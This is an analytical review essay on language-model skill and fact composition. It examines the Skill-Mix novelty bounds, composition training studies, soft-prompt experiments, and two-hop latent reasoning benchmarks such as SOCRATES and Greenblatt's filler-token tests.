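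The 2023 scores fit the theory loosely. Within the Llama 2 family, larger models did better at every k where scores weren't already near zero. But size predicted scores poorly across families. Falcon-180B-Chat mostly did worse than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which has less than half as many parameters.

### Were the combinations new?

Emily Bender and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for language models that only stitch together pieces of their training text. Yu and colleagues count a model as more than a stochastic parrot if it correctly combines skills and a topic that never occurred together in its training data. They could not search GPT-4's training data, so they estimated frequencies from RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

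They had GPT-4 judge more than 2,000 random three-sentence passages, each for one randomly chosen skill. Without the 17 common skills, the average frequency of a skill, p_s, was at most 0.0144, or about one passage in 70. A similar exercise put the average frequency of a topic, p_t, at no more than 0.0022. The collection has at most L = 5×10^10 sentences. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the expected number of training examples per combination is at most

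p_s^k × p_t × L.

For k=5 this is 0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 5×10^10, or about 0.07. For k=6 it is about 0.001. The bound holds even though some skills are more frequent than others, because the total is largest when all skills are equally frequent.

At k=5, an average of 0.07 examples per combination means that at most 7% of combinations can have occurred. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the questions, so even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, about 40% of its successes would be on new ones. At k=6, at most 0.1% of combinations can have occurred and GPT-4 got full marks on 8% of the questions, so nearly all its successes would be on new combinations. At k=4, the formula gives 4.7 examples per combination, so every combination could have occurred.

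The independence assumption is the obvious weak point. Yu and colleagues checked it for pairs of skills, but larger sets required too much computation. If sets of five skills appear with their topic twice as often as independence implies, the bound at k=5 rises from 0.07 to 0.14. This exceeds GPT-4's success rate of 0.12, so the guarantee no longer holds. At k=6, the same doubling raises the bound only to 0.002, well below the success rate of 0.08, so the guarantee hardly changes.

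The table tries some other departures from the published assumptions, one at a time.

| Assumption | Examples per combination, k=5 | Examples per combination, k=6 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Combinations twice as common | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| All uses of the skills fall in half of the text | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| Passages as long as the test allows | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Ten trillion training tokens | 0.57 | 0.008 |
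| GPT-4's success rate, for comparison | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The third row matters because skills probably cluster. A political speech, for example, is likely to contain more rhetoric than a recipe. If all the skills occurred in only half of the text, sets of five would be 16 times as common as independence predicts, and sets of six 32 times. But pairs would also be twice as common, and that should have shown up in the check on pairs. In this simple model, the guarantee at k=5 is lost if pairs are only about 15% more common than independence predicts, but at k=6 they would have to be 2.4 times as common.

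The fourth row adjusts for passage length. Yu and colleagues measured frequencies in three-sentence passages, but the test allows four sentences at k=5 and five at k=6. Longer passages have room for more skills, and the adjustment is based on the assumption that a skill's frequency grows in proportion to length. The fifth row adjusts for a training corpus larger than RedPajama, which GPT-4 may well have had.

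So the guarantee at k=5 fails under each of these changes. The guarantee at k=6 holds under any one of them, but it fails with longer passages and ten trillion tokens together, which give about 0.18 examples per combination.

The success rates are also uncertain. Yu and colleagues seem to have rescored only those of their 100 questions that contained no common skills. On average that would leave about 39 questions at k=5 and 32 at k=6, so the 12% rate at k=5 would represent about five successes and the 8% rate at k=6 two or three. The true rate at k=5 could easily be below the 7% bound, but at k=6 even a true rate of 1% would be ten times the published bound.

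The calculation is deliberately pessimistic about the model. It assumes that GPT-4 succeeds whenever a combination occurred even once in training, which is very unlikely to be true when the model has read only one such passage among billions. I think most of GPT-4's successes at k=5 probably also involved combinations it had not seen in training, though the calculation doesn't prove this.

### Learning to combine from a few thousand examples

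Large models may learn to combine skills during pretraining. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether small models can learn to do so with less training. They had GPT-4 write passages that each used one, two or three skills, and kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on those passages.

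The 101 skills were split by type. The training passages that combined two or three skills used only 53 of them, nearly all literary and rhetorical. The other 48, from areas such as logic and theory of mind, appeared in training only in single-skill passages. The table shows how often the models got full marks for combining these held-out skills on topics that were also new.

| Model and training | k=2 | k=3 | k=4 | k=5 |
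|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, before | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, single skills only | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, one to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B, before | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, single skills only | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B, one to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

The single-skill rows are the control. That training used the same kind of prompt and either made the models much better at individual skills or kept their scores near the maximum, but it barely improved LLaMA-2-13B's ability to combine three skills. The gain came from training on combined skills. It extended to skills the model had never seen combined, and to combinations of four and five skills, although no training passage had more than three.

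Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-13B on about 8,000 passages, some of which combined three skills, and it scored 11% on combining four skills drawn from the full list. When they trained it on about 10,000 passages with only one or two skills each, it scored 1%, so more data doesn't explain the higher score.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" for combining things. They note that this goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, in which a model can't combine more skills than its training passages contain. A narrower reading is that the examples may have taught the models to fit several requirements into very few sentences, for instance by using subordinate clauses that each meet one requirement. That general ability would transfer to new skills, but it concerns planning a short passage more than how reasoning, metaphor and the rest interact. The experiment doesn't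 separate these readings. High costs also kept Zhao and colleagues from repeating the training runs with different random seeds.

The study also applied the novelty calculation, which gives a bound of 11% at k=5 for a model trained on two trillion tokens. After about 1,000 passages with four skills were added to the training data, LLaMA-2-13B scored 16% and Mistral-7B 23% on the uncommon literary and rhetorical skills. On the full list, both scored 6%. The scores above 11% suggest that the models combined skills in new ways, but this inference depends on the fragile k=5 bound, and on a frequency averaged over all the uncommon skills rather than measured for the literary and rhetorical ones.

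### Graders, labels and computations

GPT-4 graded its own answers, so its scores may be biased. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat gave itself full marks on 90% of questions at k=2, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on 28%. Yu and colleagues report that LLaMA-2 favoured models from its own family and that the GPT models had a similar but smaller bias. GPT-4 also scored well when LLaMA-2 graded it, getting 63% at k=5 and 27% at k=6, though on only 30 questions at each k. Yu and colleagues argue that the best model can probably grade itself because grading is easier than answering, but they advise having people spot-check the grades.

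Five researchers also graded five of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's marks differed from the human average by 0.257 points per criterion, and the researchers' marks had a standard deviation of 0.261. GPT-4 therefore graded about as well as a person, on a task where people disagree. The researchers were stricter about whether a passage made sense, a point that the model graders usually awarded in more than 90% of cases. This leniency is a problem because a passage that includes the required skills but doesn't make sense should lose that point.

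Rare grading errors can matter when scores are low. If a grader wrongly gave full marks to 3% of passages, keeping the best of three attempts would give a model a score of about 9% even if none of its answers were correct, slightly more than GPT-4's 8% at k=6. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that errors are not this frequent. They regraded the answers of their fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B with Claude 3 Opus, a model from a different company. At k=5, GPT-4 gave full marks on 6% of questions, and both graders gave full marks on 5%. At k=3, the figures were 33% and 29%. Claude gave higher marks overall and its grades showed the same improvement from training, so a bias in GPT-4 toward its own style can't explain the improvement.

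A harder problem is that the count of combinations treats every named skill as distinct, though some overlap. The full list of skills, which Zhao and colleagues printed, contains both "red herring" and "diversion", which have nearly the same definition. It also contains "fallacy" alongside more than a dozen particular fallacies, any of which would seem to qualify. One clause can therefore earn points for two skills. If the six skills named in a question amount to only four distinct ones, the relevant bound is closer to the one for k=4, where the average combination may have several examples in training.

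The named skills may also not correspond to anything inside the model. "Metaphor" could cover many separate operations, and modus ponens and statistical syllogism (most people are tall; Gareth is a person; so Gareth is probably tall) could share one. This is compatible with Arora and Goyal's theory, which needs no list of skills, and they expect models to have found many skills that nobody has named. But the novelty calculation uses the human list, so a mismatch would weaken it. Yu and colleagues hoped that other groups would build versions of the test with quite different skills. If a model did equally well on several such lists, its success would be harder to attribute to the overlaps in any one list.

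Even if a combination of skills is new, a model may not have to do anything new to produce it. At k=4, Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a passage about duelling that used four skills: self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and folk physics. In the passage, a duellist calls the fight a dance with steel and victory as certain as an object's fall. He then reasons that he must be nimble because most duellists of his reputation are, and says that only uneven ground could defeat him. The opening line covers both metaphor and folk physics. The other two skills get about a sentence each, and the passage would still make sense if either were removed. A model could write much of it by handling one skill at a time and staying on topic.

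GPT-4 could also have worked in this way, because the definitions were in the prompt, each word it wrote became input for the next, and it could revise a complete draft. A table of stored passages couldn't produce such answers for random sets of six skills, so the results are good evidence against that kind of memorisation. They are compatible with a model that uses the same operations across different kinds of writing, and also with one that has separate machinery for, say, metaphors in each kind. Skill-Mix never requires a model to pass a result from one skill to another within a single forward pass, so a model could do very well on it and still get the birth year of a book's author wrong.

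## Does learning skills separately teach a model to use them together?

A model's failure to combine skills is easier to interpret when researchers have taught it those skills themselves, because it is then much less likely to have failed for lack of one of them. Three explanations remain. The model may have learned a version of a skill that works only under its training conditions. It may have both skills in general form but be unable to use them together in one answer. Or it may not recognise that the prompt asks for both. The remedy for the first problem is better training on each skill, for the second a separate model call for each step, and for the third a clearer prompt. Seeing which remedy works is therefore one rough way to tell the explanations apart.

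### Two skills in one call

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes an unusually strict test. The researchers taught small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families six ways of changing a string of digits, such as moving the first digit to the end or swapping each pair of neighbours. They froze each model's weights and trained only a "soft prompt" for each skill. A soft prompt is a block of learned numbers, here the size of 20 tokens, that goes into the input where words would normally go. Training adjusts the block until the model, given the block and a string, writes the transformed string.

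To combine two skills, the researchers put both blocks before the string, in the order the skills are to be applied. For example, moving the first digit of 26647378 to the end gives 66473782, and swapping the digits in each successive pair then gives 66747328. Because the researchers supply the blocks, the model doesn't have to work out which skills it needs.

In the one-call condition, the model reads both blocks and has to write 66747328 directly. In the two-call condition, it first writes 66473782 using only the first block, and the researchers then give it that string with only the second block. Even in one call, the model runs a forward pass for every digit, but it has no room to write the intermediate string. If a pair works in two calls, each skill works by itself and the second can handle what the first produces, so a failure in one call must come from running them together. Two calls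 also give the model more computation, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from writing the intermediate result.

The researchers repeated the test with six edits to short records, such as putting the surname first or adding 5 to a total. The table gives mean accuracy over all the ordered pairs they compared.

| Task and model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100% |
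| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% figure includes a training run in which the model failed to learn one skill. Without that run, the figure is 98.1%. Unreliable skills can't explain the gap, because on three of the four digit models the product of the two skills' separate accuracies was essentially 100%. Independent errors would therefore have produced almost no failures.

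Berthon and colleagues reported that separately trained soft prompts can combine without further training. The newer study repeated their digit test and found similar overall scores, but accuracy depended heavily on order. For one pair of skills, it was about 13% in one order and between 44% and 90% in the other, although both orders have the same correct answer.

The wrong answers don't point to a single cause. More than half of the digit outputs matched neither the correct answer nor any simple error, such as leaving out one skill. When editing records, the models usually made the first edit but often left out the second. Transplanting internal states from successful runs helped in some cases but didn't reveal a common mechanism.

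Soft prompts were fragile even without a second skill. Leaving 20 empty positions between the soft prompt and the digits cut the skill's success from at least 80% to below 20% in 63 of 66 cases. The researchers therefore retrained the skills with random material inserted into half of the examples. On the smallest model, all the retrained skills worked despite such insertions, but the median accuracy for pairs of skills used in one call was still only 0.3%.

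Ordinary written instructions did better on the record edits. On the 7B model, they came within 10 points of two-call accuracy for 16 of the 18 pairs that edited different fields, but fell well short for all six pairs in which the order of the edits mattered. Changing a name and a total only requires following both instructions, while adding 5 to a total and then doubling it requires using the result of the first edit in the second. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, but it suggests that chaining the edits was harder.

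### Why did familiar partners work?

The new digit skills did combine with some operations. The researchers had first trained the models' own weights on seven operations, including sorting and reversing. They then trained each new skill alongside six of these, but never alongside another new skill. When they paired a new skill with one of those six operations, median accuracy in one call was 100% in both orders on all four models. So these models can run two operations in one call, but whether they succeed depends on which two.

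This control doesn't show why the new skill worked with the familiar operations but not with other new skills. The new skill was trained in combination with the familiar operations, but the model had also learned those operations in its own weights rather than through a soft prompt. Separating these explanations would require testing the new skill with a pretrained operation left out of its training, or with another soft prompt included in its training.

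The researchers ran a test close to the second of these. On two Qwen models, they retrained each skill's soft prompt next to those of other skills, and median accuracy on those pairs rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. The form of soft prompts alone therefore doesn't prevent them from combining. But when the researchers replaced one prompt in a pair with another soft prompt for the same operation, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though every replacement scored at least 90% by itself.

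The skills seem to have adapted to particular blocks. If each block only switched on a general "swap neighbours" operation, it shouldn't matter which block did so. Repairs also generalised poorly. On the smallest model, retraining the second skill of a pair with several different first skills raised accuracy on those pairs to 90.4%. With a first skill left out of the retraining, accuracy rose only from 5.7% to 10.4%.

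Of the three explanations, the main result best fits the one in which the model has both operations but can't call them together. The model probably doesn't fail to recognise which skills it needs, since the prompt supplies both in order, and each skill works in a separate call. Still, a skill that works only in one layout or beside certain neighbours is hardly a general operation. The result may also be specific to soft prompts, which are a much narrower way to learn than ordinary training.

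### Learning the parts and then practising the whole

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) let models write out their steps, so the models mostly don't have to hold intermediate results without writing them down. The researchers invented thousands of biographies and taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to recall facts from training and to read new facts in the prompt. The composed questions need both skills. For example, the prompt may say who a company's new chief editor is and ask for the occupation of that editor's business partner, which the model has to recall.

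Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The test questions had three levels of novelty: sequences of relations that had occurred in training, new sequences of familiar relations, and sequences with at least one relation that had not appeared in any training question. The researchers call the last level "zero-shot".

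| Training | Seen sequences | New sequences | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, parts only | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Supervised, composed questions only | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| Supervised on parts, then reinforcement on parts | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| Supervised on parts, then reinforcement on composed questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| Supervised on parts and composed questions together | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |

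The model in the second row was trained only on composed questions, about 181,000 of them. It did best wherever it knew the relations but worst when one was new, so testing it only on familiar patterns would overstate its ability. (Another table in the paper gives 7.8% for what seems to be the same zero-shot test, so the exact figure is uncertain.) Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised patterns of relations. The middle column suggests a narrower conclusion, because a model that had only memorised whole sequences should also fail on new ones, and this model got 76% of them right. It probably learned to handle each familiar relation in many positions without learning a general way to follow an unfamiliar one.

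The model trained on the parts doubled its zero-shot accuracy after reinforcement learning on 12,800 composed questions, even though none of them contained the zero-shot relations. It must already have been able to use those relations to some extent, and practice taught it to use them within a chain. Even 50 composed examples helped noticeably under either kind of training. That is very little data for learning new operations, so part of the original problem may have been recognising what the questions required.

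Reinforcement learning also changed where the model went wrong. Before it, 86% of the errors Cheng and colleagues examined came from reading the prompt, usually early in the chain. Afterward, 70% came from recalling facts, usually near the end.

In three repeated runs, models that had started with the parts and models that had started with composed questions received the same reinforcement learning. On zero-shot questions, which involved unfamiliar relations, the first group averaged 48.8% and the second 31.5%. The two groups scored about the same on new sequences of familiar relations, so learning the parts first helped mainly with unfamiliar ones.

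Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is necessary to teach a model to combine skills, but the last row of the table weakens the claim. Supervised training on a mixture of parts and composed questions reached 43.3%, much closer to the best result than to the result of supervised training on either alone. Both successful methods give the model practice on the parts and on composed questions.

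### When does reinforcement learning teach composition?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or makes existing ones more reliable. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that models can use reinforcement learning to learn new skills by composing old ones. Their task involved nested transformations of strings, according to He, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less favourable result with chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had first been trained on supervised examples of two-problem chains. Without any composed examples in that earlier training, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could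 solve the individual problems.

The results may differ because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to strengthen. After learning the parts, Cheng and colleagues' model already got 24% to 35% of composed questions right. A model that almost never completes a chain produces almost no correct answers to strengthen. If so, the results conflict less than they seem to, and the outcome depends on how often the model succeeds at the start, by chance or half-learned habit.

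What the model practises also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to problems that needed two skills together. He et al. compared practice on single operations, such as inserting or deleting an item in a list, with practice on sequences of operations. Practising single operations barely improved performance on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Practising sequences improved performance on sequences and, in most cases, on single operations too.

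Their explanation begins with accumulating errors. If a model's error rate on single steps is ε, its failure rate on a task of T steps is at most

C × ε,

where C measures how well the single-step training covers the situations that arise in a sequence. With perfect coverage C equals T, so an error rate of 2% allows up to 40% failures over 20 steps. (Independent errors would give 33%.) But C grows if sequences contain situations that are rare in single-step practice, and the guarantee disappears if single-step practice never includes them. One example is a task in which several branches are ready for the next step at once. In the other direction, a sequence always contains a first step, so a model that completes sequences reliably must usually get single steps right too.

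*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar result. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on unseen four-step chains by 10 points, to 14.8%, while practice on three-step chains raised it much more. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practiced on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. Compared with ordinary practice, this raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. As with the Skill-Mix training, practice on small combinations improved accuracy on larger ones.

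Some structures remain difficult after practice. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Reinforcement learning helped models find solutions with structures they hadn't seen in training. But the models learned balanced structures first, and expressions nested mostly on the right remained difficult.

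Cheng and colleagues tested whether composition was new after reinforcement learning by giving each model up to 512 attempts per question. The model that had learned the parts first still did worse at 512 attempts than the same model after reinforcement learning. For the model trained on composed questions, the gap had closed by 32 attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar result for a transformer when the researchers knew all of its training data. Both results show that successful chains were rare before reinforcement learning, but no finite number of attempts can show that they were impossible.

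### Examples that get in the way

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing a model examples of two separate tasks helps it combine them, using 12 open models and nine composed tasks. Symbols stood for the operations. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign after them means "swap them", so the correct answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". The prompts mixed examples of the separate operations with examples of the composed task.

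Adding examples of the composed task to the prompt helped, but adding examples of the separate operations usually hurt. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and they did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. They seemed to match the question to examples with similar symbols, without treating the symbols as parts of a larger instruction.

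Adding the intermediate step to the composed examples didn't prevent this. Given "* Grow Respect #", a model might correctly write "Shrink Disrespect" but then apply both operations again and end with "Respect Grow". Liu and colleagues then labelled every example with its place in the sequence. An example of finding opposites now showed steps 1 and 2, with question marks for step 3, and an example of swapping had question marks for step 1. With 30 examples of each operation and two of the composed task, mean accuracy across the models was 64% without intermediate steps, 67% with them, and 73% with the labels as well.

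The models could already do operations like naming the opposite of "dry", and the labels added no new ones, so the improvement suggests the models had failed to recognise the composition and match each example to the right step. But most of the models were old or small, and stronger ones may need less help. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 77% to 92% with ordinary intermediate steps, and adding the labels didn't improve it further.

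### Reading an image and reasoning about it

Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, compared the accuracy of models that accept images when they did a task in one call and when they did it in two. In one test, they turned written questions into pictures, and a model either answered directly from the picture or transcribed the text in one call and answered the transcribed question in a second. They also tested simple card games and counting objects in photographs. They call the difference in accuracy between the two methods the "skill composition gap", which is different from the compositionality gap used elsewhere in this field.

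On the pictures of text, Llama 3.2 11B scored 55.4% when answering directly and 74.5% when using two calls. The gap was 22 points for one version of LLaVA but only 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Ontalvilla and colleagues used published accounts of the models' training to infer their skills, which gives less control than teaching the models those skills. Some models may also have been trained on the combined task, since Molmo's training data included mathematics problems in images.

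On average across the tests, a prompt that named the two skills and their order closed 69% and 86% of the gap for the two LLaVA models, but only 5% for Llama 3.2. The LLaVA models therefore seem to have failed largely because they didn't recognise a useful sequence of steps. Llama 3.2 seems to have had trouble using the skills together even when told to. But the second call also removes the image, so Llama 3.2 may instead reason less well with an image in its input.

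Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 on one of the card games raised its direct accuracy on that game from 11.3% to 71.9%, above the 44.2% it had scored in two calls. Similar training on pictures of school mathematics problems raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 66.9%, still below the two-call score of 81.1%.

Molmo-7B did better on the whole task than on its supposed parts. It counted objects in photographs correctly 57% of the time when answering directly, but only 16% of the time when it located the objects in one call and counted them in another. It located the objects correctly in 47% of cases and counted items in a written list correctly in 38%. Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that it had learned to count objects in images directly. If so, its success didn't depend on the two operations the researchers had used to define the task.

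## How often do models combine two known facts once shortcuts are excluded?

In the last section, researchers had mostly taught the models the skills they tested. When a model learns ordinary facts from the web, it may also have learned the answer to the combined question there, so researchers try to write questions that can't be answered without using both facts. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, answered about 8% of one such set correctly when it couldn't write out its steps. On a comparable test in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% correctly, and later models do better.

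### Two ways around the bridge entity

The correct continuation of "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the Summer Olympics took place in" is "the United States". The bridge entity is 1984, the year Johansson was born and Los Angeles hosted the Games.

A model can get from the subject to the answer without using the year. Johansson is American, and many web pages mention both her and the United States, so a model that had only learned to associate the two would finish the sentence correctly. It would also wrongly answer "the United States" for that year's Winter Olympics, which were in Yugoslavia.

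A model can also guess the answer from the relation alone, which here is the words about the Olympics. The United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, so it is a good guess whoever the sentence is about. The guess would be wrong for someone born in 1980, when Moscow hosted the Games, but over a large dataset such guesses produce a fair number of correct answers.

Removing one shortcut can leave the other in place. If we replace Johansson with an obscure Norwegian born in 1984, the association between subject and answer disappears, but the guess still works.

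### How SOCRATES removes the shortcuts

SOCRATES, a dataset that Sohee Yang and colleagues released in 2024, has a filter for each shortcut. To exclude questions that a model could answer by linking the subject directly to the answer, they searched 4.8 billion documents for each question's subject and answer and dropped the question if the two appeared together. This filter would remove the Johansson sentence. Few companies publish their training data, so such a search can only approximate what a particular model was trained on.

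Yang and colleagues checked for guessing with ablated prompts, which leave out part of the question. If a model still answers "the United States" when the prompt doesn't mention Johansson, it didn't need her birth year, so its success on the full question isn't evidence that it combined two facts. They also excluded written steps, because a model that writes "1984" first has split the two-hop question into two easy ones.

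These filters remove many questions. Yang and colleagues found that 85% of an earlier two-hop dataset was open to shortcuts, so a high score on it would have been weak evidence that a model was combining facts.

The co-occurrence filter catches only memorised pairs, so a general direct mapping, like the one from landmarks to capitals, can still get through.

The filters may also unintentionally make the test harder, because subjects that never appear in the same document as the answer tend to be obscure. A model probably recalls facts about them less reliably, which would add to the measured gap. Invented facts would give stricter control over what a model has read, but *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models combine newly taught facts much less readily.

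### An average made mostly of years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. They scored latent composability, counting only questions for which the model knew both facts. GPT-4o scored 7.6% without written steps and 92.8% with them. Misunderstanding the questions or being unable to use the facts can't explain the low score, because either problem would have made the model fail in both conditions.

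GPT-4o's 7.6% is an average of very different results. It scored 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when the bridge entity was a year. Year questions make up about 96% of the dataset, so they contribute about 5.5 of the 7.6 points (0.96 × 5.7). If the dataset had equal numbers of country and year questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%.

So the headline figure depends heavily on which questions survived the filters. That figure is low and the one for country questions is high, but neither shows how often GPT-4o could combine two facts in general. These results are from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest, though the difference between country and year questions still needs explaining.

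One possible explanation for the high scores on countries is that a subject's country helps predict many kinds of text about it, such as names, languages and currencies, so a model may work it out early whenever the subject comes up. A birth year is useful much less often. Another possible explanation is that there are few countries, which makes a general direct mapping easier to learn. Either would produce high scores, but only the first involves the bridge entity.

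### Bridges made of numbers

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt instead chose facts so unrelated that a writer would have little reason to connect them in a document. A typical question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

Numbers make convenient bridges because they can link almost any two lists. An age of 35, for example, can pick out the element with atomic number 35, the 35th US state to join the union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize in 1935. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases that are almost names. "The 17th US president" is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that a question about that president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

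A response counted as correct only if it began with the answer. In Greenblatt's checks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.7% on the single hops and 96.8% on the full questions with reasoning allowed. Nearly all its failures without reasoning were therefore failures to combine facts it knew. Older models probably knew fewer of the facts, so their low scores are harder to interpret.

Greenblatt also tried adding filler tokens (irrelevant text) between the question and the answer, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300.

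| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best set-up | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Accuracy dropped more steeply than it would have if each extra hop had reduced it by the same proportion. Gemini 3 Pro kept a little over half its accuracy from two hops to three, and at that rate it would have answered almost 20% of the four-hop questions correctly. A limit on the number of steps that fit into one forward pass would explain the steeper drop, though the four-hop questions may also have been harder in other ways.

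Nearly all the questions in this dataset depend on a number, so its bridges resemble the years in SOCRATES more than the countries. GPT-4o scored 5.7% on the SOCRATES questions with years as bridges, and GPT-4 scored about the same on this dataset. The datasets are too different for an exact comparison, but Gemini 3 Pro's 60% is probably progress on the kind of question that earlier models got wrong most often.

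Accuracy still depends on which facts the questions use. On a subset of questions that Greenblatt expected to be about better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. He tentatively suggests that Gemini's fell because it is unusually good at recalling award winners, who don't appear in the subset.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores may be inflated because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt began the model's response for it, which usually made it answer immediately, and he marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. But the service he used might have omitted some reasoning from the responses. He puts the chance that this seriously inflated the results at a little under 10%. Two observations support his estimate. Hidden reasoning should have helped with four-hop questions too. It should also have helped more when he raised the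 limit of 20 tokens per response, but accuracy hardly changed.

### Why would counting to 300 help?

Filler differs from a chain of thought because the model doesn't choose the numbers, so it can't use them to write down Tesla's age. The numbers only make the prompt longer, which allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

The improvement therefore can't come from extra steps in sequence. The extra positions may let the model search for several facts at once, or keep more candidates for the intermediate answer. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. A transformer processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, so in the first copy it processes "Which element" before it has read anything about Tesla. When it processes those words in the second copy, it can use the whole question. This can't fully explain the improvement, though,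 because a list of numbers works as well.

Whatever the mechanism, Opus 4 answered almost twice as many two-hop questions correctly with filler, without learning anything new. Filler therefore removes an obstacle to performance, not a lack of competence, and nobody had identified that obstacle beforehand. The measured gap also depends on the prompt as well as the model. If we treat Opus 4 as knowing all the facts, its compositionality gap is 83% without filler and 69% with it.

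Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 the facts in tables, for example a list of Nobel Prize winners by year. When he repeated the question and tables, it answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-hop questions correctly. So the model has enough layers to follow four links if it can find each one by matching text in the prompt. Its difficulty seems to be retrieving facts from its own weights one after another.

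Models also don't automatically follow links between facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a question of seven short sentences. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three said that somebody else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asked for a birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The eight-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. These models are far smaller than Opus 4.5 and had much less training, so the ability to follow two links seems to develop late and to be easily disrupted at first.

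### Adding facts and chaining them

A model can fail a two-hop question because it has trouble recalling two facts in one forward pass, whether or not one depends on the other. Greenblatt tested this by asking models to add two numbers they had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. A model can look up both numbers at the same time, then add 92 and 76.

In January 2023, Leo Gao used this question in a prediction that models would still be unable to combine facts without written steps by 2026. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (82, so lead). With filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered this correctly 80% of the time, and Opus 4.5 never did.

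One question can be unusually easy or hard, so Greenblatt built a dataset around each.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two facts and name the element with that number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.5's prompt contained the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro's contained filler. On the second task, Opus 4.5 lost more than nine tenths of its correct answers and Gemini 3 Pro lost three fifths. The second task adds one lookup to the first, and the models know the periodic table very well, so accuracy would hardly have fallen if the extra lookup were as reliable as it is when asked separately. Difficulty recalling two facts at once can't explain the drop, since both tasks require it. The two sets of sums differ slightly because Greenblatt left atomic numbers out of the second.

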